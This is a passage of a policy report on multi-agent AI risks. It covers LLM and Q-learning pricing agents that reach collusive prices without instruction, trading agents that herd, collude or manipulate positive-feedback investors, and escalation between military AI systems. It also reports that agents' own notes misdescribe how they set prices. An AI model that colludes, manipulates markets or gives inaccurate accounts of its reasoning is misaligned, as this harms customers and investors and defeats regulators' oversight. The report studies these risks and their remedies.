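### Are the agents strategic or just stuck?

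Economists disagree about why pricing agents reach high prices in simulations. The agents may have learned that a price cut brings retaliation, as the punishments in the 2020 experiment suggest. Or they may have stopped trying new prices before they found that a lower one would earn more. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that too little exploration can produce prices that look collusive. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices also depend on whether a program learns from what other prices would have earned.

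Bichler and colleagues offer some support for the second explanation. They made seven conventional learning programs compete in pairs in the market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB had reached competitive prices. When both programs could work out what every other price would have earned, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. Pairs without that information typically needed about 600,000. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take nearly 70 years to go through 600,000 periods, so customers might never see the competitive prices.

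For language models, the evidence is mixed. Inserting the worry about price wars changed prices, which suggests that the threat of retaliation plays some part. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the Fish experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price up and down. That pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, but also with simple imitation.

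Lee's agents often seem stuck. After period 30, when a rival had just undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude agents did so only 18% of the time. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at the agents' opening price of 3.00. A competent cartel would not choose that price, because each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

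Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but whether a regulator's test works would depend on the explanation. Harrington's proposed test, described in the previous section, shows a program a rival's price cut and checks for retaliation. An agent that keeps its price high out of inertia would pass because it would not retaliate.

### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to tell agents in the prompt not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the price that two patient agents charged fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That is well below the competitive price of 1.47 and just above the production cost of 1 per unit. A profit-seeking firm would not choose such an instruction, and an authority would struggle to check that a firm was using it.

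Garra's result was weaker. Agents whose prompt told them not to undermine profitability scored 0.57 on an index based on prices. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market cut this to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Agents whose prompt said that undercutting a competitor usually sells more scored −0.17 without any warning. So an ordinary change in wording lowered the score more than the attempt at regulation did.

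*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from a written ban on collusion. In its market, unlike those in the other two studies, two firms choose how much of two products to make, and they collude by dividing the products between them. The study tested six pairings of models, with 90 runs under each set of rules, far more than in the other two. The three studies used different models, markets and wording, so nobody can say in advance whether an instruction will work for a new agent.

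### Penalties and outside enforcement

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had more success using a separate program to enforce a published set of rules and penalties. The program monitored the market, opened cases when it found signs of coordination and applied the penalties. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

Garra tested simulated damages, which grew the longer an agent charged above the competitive price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their profit after the deduction. Their index fell from 0.57 to 0.08, again over seven runs. Garra also added a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level, which pushed the index below zero. Part of that drop would be expected from any new competitor.

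Penalties like Garra's would be hard to apply outside a simulation. The penalty formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate because the experiment fixed costs and demand in advance. A competition authority would have to estimate these prices. Critics raise the same difficulty when they object to punishing high prices without proof of an agreement.

### Auditing what an agent has done

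Hartline, Long and Zhang's audit of sellers' own data, introduced in the previous section, avoids some of this difficulty. It estimates regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned if, every time it charged a particular price, it had charged a certain other price instead and its rivals had behaved the same. In Lee's market, when all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. Any one of them could have earned about 0.355 by charging 1.60 while the others stayed at 2.05, so its regret is about 0.15. If all four charge 1.33, the regret is zero.

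A colluding seller accepts this regret because it expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price, but the audit is designed to ignore that reason. It would therefore flag both retaliation and inertia, without requiring proof of the agent's reasoning. Bichler and colleagues cite a related result for a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. If both sellers use a learning method that eliminates this kind of regret, their profits fall to almost zero.

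To pass the audit, an agent must have tried enough different prices to show what each would have earned, and some of those trials will lose money. An honest firm might fail the audit if it keeps prices steady to avoid annoying its customers. Hartline and colleagues worked out mathematically how much data the audit needs, but they did not test it on real shops.

### Who can detect the problem, and who is learning to prevent it

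Detecting harm from pricing software depends on someone collecting the right data. Economists could study German petrol stations in detail because the stations must report their price changes to a unit of the federal cartel office. Few other markets have a similar requirement. Even in this market, the first results appeared in 2020, three years after the software spread.

The agents' notes are a poor guide to how they priced. Lee's DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs that ended near the competitive level, while GPT agents rarely mentioned collusion, even when they charged more than a monopolist would. An investigator who relied on the notes could easily accuse the wrong firm.

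Researchers have found that a pricing agent's prompt, what it can see of rivals' prices and how its history is presented all affect how competitively it prices, but they have not found a setup that keeps it competitive regardless of which other agents it faces. The 2026 experiments changed instructions, information, penalties or the mix of sellers. None retrained a language model to price competitively while still earning its owner a reasonable profit.

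University economists, business-school researchers and computer scientists produced most of this work. Of the teams whose language-model experiments are described here, only Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues present theirs as alignment research. They also draw on Hammond and colleagues' classification of multi-agent risks, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published, so alignment funding has had at least an indirect influence.

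Such experiments can be very cheap. Garra spent roughly $100 on access to the model, although Keppo and colleagues needed more than 2,000 hours of computing. A modest grant could pay for many more simulations, including attempts at retraining, but it could not buy the price records and agent settings of firms that already use language models to set prices. A competition authority with investigative powers can demand those records and settings.

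## Do market safeguards contain cascades among AI trading agents?

An exchange can stop trading when prices fall too fast without proving that the sellers agreed on anything or finding out why their programs sold. Financial regulators therefore start from a stronger position than competition authorities, who usually need to know how a high price came about. They also have more experience, because automated traders were triggering each other's trades long before language models were used in markets.

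### The flash crash, step by step

The fullest official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It follows the crash almost second by second.

1. By 2:30 pm, worries about European government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones share index down by about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, had shrunk by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion.
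2. At 2:32 pm a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion. When the same firm had last sold that many, it worked partly by hand and took more than five hours. This time it took 20 minutes.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These traders avoid holding much for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their positions. Trading volume soared, so the fund manager's volume-based program sold faster, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.
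4. In about 15 seconds after 2:45 pm, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

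The fall in prices had already spread from futures to shares, because traders who bought the cheap futures sold matching shares to lock in a profit. Many share dealers' systems then paused automatically because prices were moving so unusually, which left fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm.

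Financial Planning, a trade publication, identified the fund manager as Waddell & Reed and reported that its trader had picked the algorithm from a pull-down menu. Other algorithms could take account of price and time as well as volume. The CME objected to the emphasis on this one sale, pointing out that more than half of it took place while the market was rising. The staff's figures support this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause came. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). That seems right, because the sale was large but turned into a crash only when many other programs reacted to it.

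### How selling feeds on itself

A simple formula shows how such reactions add up. Suppose that every 1% fall in price triggers automated selling that pushes the price down by another k%. An initial fall of x% then grows to

x + kx + k²x + … = x ÷ (1 − k), provided that k is below 1.

If each 1% fall in price triggers selling that lowers the price by another k%, an initial 1% fall grows to 2% when k is 0.5, 10% when k is 0.9 and 20% when k is 0.95. Once k reaches 1, the price keeps falling until new buyers arrive or somebody stops the trading.

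One can think of k as the net selling that a 1% fall triggers, divided by the selling needed to lower the price by 1%. If ten funds each sell $10 million of shares after a 1% fall, and it takes $200 million of selling to lower the price by 1%, then k is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. If three of the funds use a different strategy and buy $10 million each, net selling drops to $40 million, k falls to 0.2, and a 1% fall ends at 1.25%. But if all ten sell and the market can absorb only half as much, k reaches 1. Offers to buy E-minis had already shrunk by slightly more than half before the 2010 sale started.

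Similar agents raise k in both ways, because more of them sell at the same moment and fewer are left to buy. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which oversees UK financial stability, explained why AI traders might become alike (Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep*). Human traders have limited attention and notice different things, which gives the market some variety. AI agents could all read nearly all the available data, and investors would move money to whichever design performed best, until few people had a reason to fund another. Hall called this an intuition and accepted that a market of AI traders might be as diverse as today's.

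His second worry was about the initial fall. Researchers have shown that changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a neural network classify a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. A trading agent with the same weakness might switch from buying to heavy selling after a trivial price change, and its manager could not easily tell whether the agent had found something important or made a mistake.

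### Checks on a single firm

Six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker that gives customers access to an exchange must check their orders before they go out and block any that would take a customer past a preset credit limit or whose price or size looks like an error. Previously, some brokers had let customers' programs trade without these checks.

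These checks matter most when one firm's software breaks. On 1 August 2012, a faulty system at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule.

European rules cover in more detail how firms build and run their algorithms. RTS 6, a detailed standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market and show that they will not contribute to disorderly trading. Each year firms must also check that their systems could cope with twice the peak volume of the previous six months. They must have a "kill functionality" that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the national regulators,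 addressed algorithmic trading again in a February 2026 briefing.

Such checks probably would not have prevented the flash crash. Rule 15c3-5 does not cover futures, and a similar rule for futures would probably have let the Waddell & Reed sale through, because the fund manager could pay, wanted to sell and sent no mistaken orders. RTS 6 might have done better, since a careful test could have revealed what happens when a program sells faster as volume rises. But the firm would have needed a test market in which other programs traded more in response to its selling, and firms do not have their rivals' algorithms to test against.

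Precautions that protect one firm can raise k. The high-frequency traders sold because they limit how much they hold, and share dealers' systems paused because the prices looked wrong. Each firm acted sensibly, but together they left the market with hardly any buyers. Hall wants trading agents to have internal stop limits and a kill switch. Any manager should want these, but if a hundred similar agents have the same stop limit, one price fall will trigger them all.

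### Checks on the whole market

Trading halts and price bands apply to everyone trading, whatever each firm is doing. In 2010 the United States had a market-wide halt, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 pm even that would not have stopped trading. Under the present rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the index was more than 8% down at its lowest point, so the 7% halt would have stopped trading.

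Price bands apply to individual shares and take effect sooner than market-wide halts. Most large US shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, except near the close, when the band is wider. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands prevent a share from suddenly dropping to a penny. The EU also requires its exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

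In the formula, a halt cuts the series off after a few terms and gives buyers time to return, which lowers k when trading resumes. The CME's pause in 2010 lasted five seconds, which was too short for people to confer but long enough for new offers to arrive. So a halt can work without much human judgement, and there is no obvious reason it should work less well on AI agents than on the trading programs of 2010.

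Trading halts can also cause problems. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and withdrew them within the week, after investors hurried to sell before the next halt could lock them in. An AI agent that plans ahead could also learn to sell before a halt. On 24 August 2015, American price bands triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds. So many pauses made it harder for traders to keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it held.

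Many markets have no exchange that can halt trading, because dealers trade currencies and most government bonds directly with each other. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, then recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, found that a pause in sterling futures trading on the CME exchange had probably made matters worse. Some dealers relied on the futures price and pulled back from trading when they lost it. Market-wide safeguards against a cascade among AI agents would be much weaker in bonds or currencies than in shares.

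### Do AI investors run for the exit together?

Four economists tested Hall's concern about similar agents in a game where every investor in a mutual fund is an AI agent (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, summarising their 2025 European Central Bank working paper, *Ex Machina*). Each agent decides alone whether to redeem its shares, which means selling them back to the fund for cash. Investors should stay when the economy is strong and redeem when it is very weak. In between, theory allows two outcomes, because it makes sense to stay if everyone else stays and to redeem if everyone else redeems, as in a bank run.

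Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners also used in the pricing experiments, with large language models. The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the economy was strong enough that none of them should have. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after the idea that someone burned once by a stove will never touch one again, even when it is cold.

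Suppose that staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8, while redeeming always pays 1. If a program's estimate of the value of staying starts at 1.8 and moves halfway towards each new result, a single loss cuts it to 0.9, below the value of redeeming. The program is then unlikely to choose staying again, so it may never get the results that would correct its estimate.

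The language models avoided this trap because they did not learn from repeated payoffs. None of them redeemed when the economy was strong. But in the middle range, identical models with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Some redeemed and some stayed, and it was hard to predict how many would redeem.

Copies of one language model can disagree, while separate Q-learning programs can exit together, which complicates the common worry that firms using the same model will all sell at once. The article treats the disagreement as a risk because it makes behaviour hard to predict, but it may also be useful, since investors who stay keep k low. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their beliefs moved closer together and they acted alike. This made them easier to predict, but it is an improvement only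 if they stay when they should. The Q-learning programs ignored the information.

The game is simplified, and real agents would have different owners and instructions. Still, the experiment gives regulators a reason to ask how an agent learned to trade as well as which company supplied it. The economists suggest circuit breakers as one remedy, which would treat both kinds of agent the same.

### Trading agents that learn to collude

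Trading agents could also harm a market without crashing it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji put Q-learning programs into a simulated market as speculators who know more than others about an asset's true value. The more such a speculator trades, the faster the price moves towards that value and the less profit remains. Competing speculators trade heavily anyway, because otherwise a rival would take the profit, whereas a cartel would hold back and let the mispricing last.

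The programs learned to trade less heavily. They earned more than competitive profits without any agreement or communication, and prices reflected the asset's value less well. Dou and his co-authors found two ways this could happen. In markets with little random trading, a program could treat an unusually large price move as a sign that a rival had traded heavily, and respond by trading heavily itself. The threat of this response deterred rivals from trading heavily. In noisier markets the programs could not deter each other this way, but after chance losses they learned to avoid heavy trading and seldom went back to it, much like the fund investors who learned to redeem.

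Collusion of this kind does not by itself start a cascade. But Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes more recent work by Dou and Goldstein, which shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. These investors raise k. If AI agents can profit from triggering their trades, a regulator cannot assume that every cascade is accidental.

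The law is weaker on collusion among trading agents than on crashes. Price-fixing law requires an agreement or a concerted practice, as it does in retail. American rules against market manipulation generally require intent, which is hard to establish for a Q-learning program or for an owner who only told it to make money. EU rules put more weight on effects, such as false or misleading signals about an asset, but an agent that trades less than a competitor would is not obviously misleading anyone.

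### The Bank of England grows more worried

The Bank of England has said more than most authorities about trading agents, and its tone has changed faster than its description of the market. In May 2024 Hall described a possible future. He understood that firms used deep learning to look for trading signals and left the trading to simpler, more predictable programs. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as something to watch for, along with closer links between areas such as trading in gilts (British government bonds).

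The committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April 2026, saying the Bank was already running simulations to test for herding (Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The FPC judged that month that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise quickly.

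Breeden went further in a speech in June, saying that the frameworks regulators rely on "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). She was talking about shopping and payments as well as trading. She also asked whether markets need guardrails that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). If such a switch turned off only the AI agents, it would have the same flaw as the automatic pauses of 2010, because some of those agents would be buyers.

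By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents showing how hard it is to control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) recognised that harm could arise even if every agent worked as intended, but it still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

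A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, supports that description. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, while 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers the whole financial industry and only the firms that took part, so it cannot show how much trading is done by agents, but it gives no sign that they already dominate trading.

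The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI. He and Breeden do not necessarily disagree, because Breeden doubts whether the existing rules suit agents, and British regulators already have broad powers to write new rules for financial firms.

International work has so far focused on individual firms. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. According to Business Quarter, it covers 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. A bank could follow such practices and still run an agent that sells at the same time as other firms' agents.

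US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November about herding, collusion and manipulation by trading algorithms. The Fed had just found that 87% of the contacts it surveyed considered AI a salient risk to the financial system, as CNA reported in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. But those contacts cited cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and disappointing AI profits. General concern about AI in finance is therefore a poor measure of how much work is being done on the risks from trading agents.

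### What regulators can see, and what they know about design

Regulators can detect a crash more easily than they can find out which agents caused it and whether those agents are likely to do it again. Europe has made some progress by requiring a firm that reports a trade to its regulator to identify the algorithm responsible. In the United States, the monitoring system known as the Consolidated Audit Trail was still missing five years after the flash crash. It has collected orders in shares and options since 2020, but it does not cover futures, where the crash began. Neither the European nor the American system was designed to show whether the agents at two firms run on the same model or learned from the same data, which a regulator would need to know to estimate k before a crisis.

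The FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. This should help when an agent malfunctions. But a firm whose agent joins a wave of selling while working as intended might not think it has anything to report.

Central banks have also started to study how the design of agents affects a market, which competition authorities have hardly begun to do for pricing. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank use language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market to find which design features lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether agents' objectives can include public policy goals, so central banks are funding work very close to alignment research. A donor who funded another general simulation of herding would add to work that well-resourced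 institutions already do with better access to the firms concerned.

No one working on this problem has yet trained a trading agent that earns a competitive return and also avoids selling when others rush to sell. Few firms will pay for that research unless a regulator requires it, because a firm whose agent kept buying in a crash would risk heavy losses, while every other investor would benefit from the steadier prices.

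## Does arms control address escalation between military AI systems?

Arms control depends on what rival states agree to do, because nobody can order their armed forces to change their software the way competition authorities and market regulators can with firms. Diplomats have discussed AI weapons for more than a decade, but mostly to settle a question only loosely related to escalation.

### Three routes to escalation

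The most familiar worry about escalation is speed. Suppose two patrol ships have automated defences that respond to each other's moves within five seconds, while their commanders need ten minutes to work out what is happening. The ships could make 120 moves before either commander gave an order. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites warnings by Paul Scharre that algorithms may act faster than people can deliberate and by James Johnson that AI could leave less time for nuclear decisions.

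Armed forces have a reason to accept this risk if it lets them act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) If one side cuts human review to gain time, the other has a reason to do the same, even if both would be safer keeping it.

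Commanders could also misread an adversary's automated system. When an unmanned boat turns towards a warship, the captain cannot tell from the turn alone whether a person ordered it, the software chose it within its instructions, or the software failed. Such errors matter even if they are rare. If each encounter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error and there are 10,000 independent encounters a year, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 63%.

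AI systems that control no weapons can still escalate a crisis through the advice they give. A model that summarises intelligence or drafts options for a general may favour force. If the other side's general uses a similar model, each tougher response may provoke another. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments clearly specify which decisions people must make. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

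### A lawful weapon can still start a war

The main talks on military AI concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Delegates argue about whether such weapons can be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking.

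An autonomous boat could follow all these rules and still start a war. For example, it could sink another country's unmanned naval vessel in disputed waters with no civilians nearby, hitting a military target and killing nobody. The UN Charter, a separate body of law, governs whether a state may use force at all. A model that only advises a general does not count as an autonomous weapon, whatever it recommends, because it selects no targets itself.

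Even the treaty that humanitarian groups want would leave much of the escalation problem unaddressed. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, radars and missile launchers. This would protect many civilians, but it would still let one nuclear power's autonomous weapons fire on another's fleet.

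### The Seventh Review Conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons.

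The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years. According to the Turkish outlet A News, the experts will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the discussion, while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The United States, Britain, France, Germany,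 Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not want binding rules either, while about 100 states did.

The experts had met the same obstacle in September. Their draft included a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but the chair cut it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

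Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there in favour of negotiations. Campaigners against landmines took a similar route when they went outside this convention and won a separate ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. The ban still saves lives in the countries that did, but a limit on escalation works only if both sides in a likely crisis accept it. The consensus rule therefore does less damage here than campaigners suggest, because a treaty on escalation would achieve little without the major military powers.

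### Escalation in the experts' text

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, does not mention escalation or what happens when two autonomous systems meet. Its most relevant passage says that states should make "unintended engagements" less likely through clear interfaces, guidance and training for operators.

Several of the draft's provisions might still help. Under the draft, states should limit how long and where an autonomous weapon operates and how many attacks it can make. A cap on attacks would have stopped the two patrol ships long before their 120th move. States should also be able to switch the weapon off in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself. They should reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. The draft also calls for testing in realistic simulations. A state could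 include an adversary's systems in these tests, but the draft does not call for that.

The version the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 is weaker. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only humanitarian law, whereas the earlier version covered all international law. Both changes matter for escalation, because the narrower scope leaves out the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, and a government that wants to prove a shot was accidental must be able to trace the system's actions.

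The chair summarised the final text for delegates a week later, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that he listed a description of the weapons, the relevant humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not escalation.

Turkey's delegation also gave its reading of the text, according to another United Nations transcript. In its view, the text allows a weapon to protect itself autonomously if a person has approved the mission's limits beforehand, and does not require states to share source code or training data. Other states may read it differently. But the two patrol ships would come to fire on each other through automated self-protection, which Turkey has already said it considers compatible with human control.

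### Pledges on nuclear weapons and military AI

Governments have addressed escalation more directly outside these talks, usually in non-binding documents. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such statement between the two countries, as Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some version of this pledge, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

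The pledge covers only the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. A president who alone can order a launch may still rely on an AI system to judge whether an attack is under way and to draft possible responses. The pledge also doesn't cover conventional weapons, although a nuclear crisis would probably begin with their use.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's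 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An interview with one side's finance minister is weak evidence of a military commitment. Limiting autonomy only for "major" actions would also leave a gap, since escalation tends to start with minor ones.

The UN General Assembly has named the problem more clearly. In a December 2024 resolution on military AI, it listed miscalculation and escalation among the risks and asked states for their views. A year later, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. It covers more of this process than the leaders' pledges do, but it is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

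Support for the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI, has fallen. About 60 states, but not China, endorsed the 2024 Seoul summit's plan, which included human control over nuclear decisions. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test their systems and to be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The first version included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. Many of the endorsing states are American allies, which are unlikely to face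 American forces in a crisis.

The newest arrangement is between the right two countries, the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something they had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned it alongside the testing of advanced models before release, so it may deal mainly with civilian AI.

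A separate military agreement could matter more. After the same summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The ministry did not explain whether this meant a new hotline, procedures for the existing ones or a list of events that would trigger a call, and the White House left the memorandum out of its list of results (UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*). Officers from both sides discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

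### How a confidence-building measure works

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding. The classic example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which followed years of American and Soviet warships shadowing and harassing each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

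The agreement left both navies free to keep and build whatever ships they liked. It set rules for what they did when they met:

- Ships had to stay well clear of each other and avoid manoeuvring through the other side's formations.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship.
- Ships operating close together had to signal what they were about to do.
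- Each side gave several days' notice of exercises that would endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and the two navies met every year to review them.

Before 1972, a crew that pointed a gun at an American ship might have been attacking, practicing or just bored. Once fewer crews pointed guns for practice or provocation, captains faced fewer false alarms and could take a real warning more seriously. Officers could also complain at the yearly meetings, which were less public than a diplomatic protest, and neither navy had to trust the other's intentions for any of this to work.

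The rules could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, the Yorktown and the Caron, in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The United States and China have had similar arrangements since 2014, when they signed memoranda on encounters at sea and on notice of major military activities. They added an annex on aircraft in 2015. Their officers reviewed the encounter rules again in Shanghai in November 2026, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. But these arrangements can fail in the crises they are meant for. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards,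 according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Some of the 1972 rules would suit autonomous systems well. Software can keep a fixed distance from foreign ships more reliably than a sailor can, and the other side can measure that distance. But the 1972 agreement tells captains to stay "well clear" and relies on their seamanship to judge what that means, while a programmer would need an exact number.

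Pledges of human control are much harder to check than rules on what weapons do. A captain who sees a gun turn towards the ship cannot tell whether a person or a program turned it. States that want a rule they can enforce on each other would therefore do better to agree on what unmanned ships and aircraft may do near foreign forces than on who must approve those actions.

### Crises played by language models

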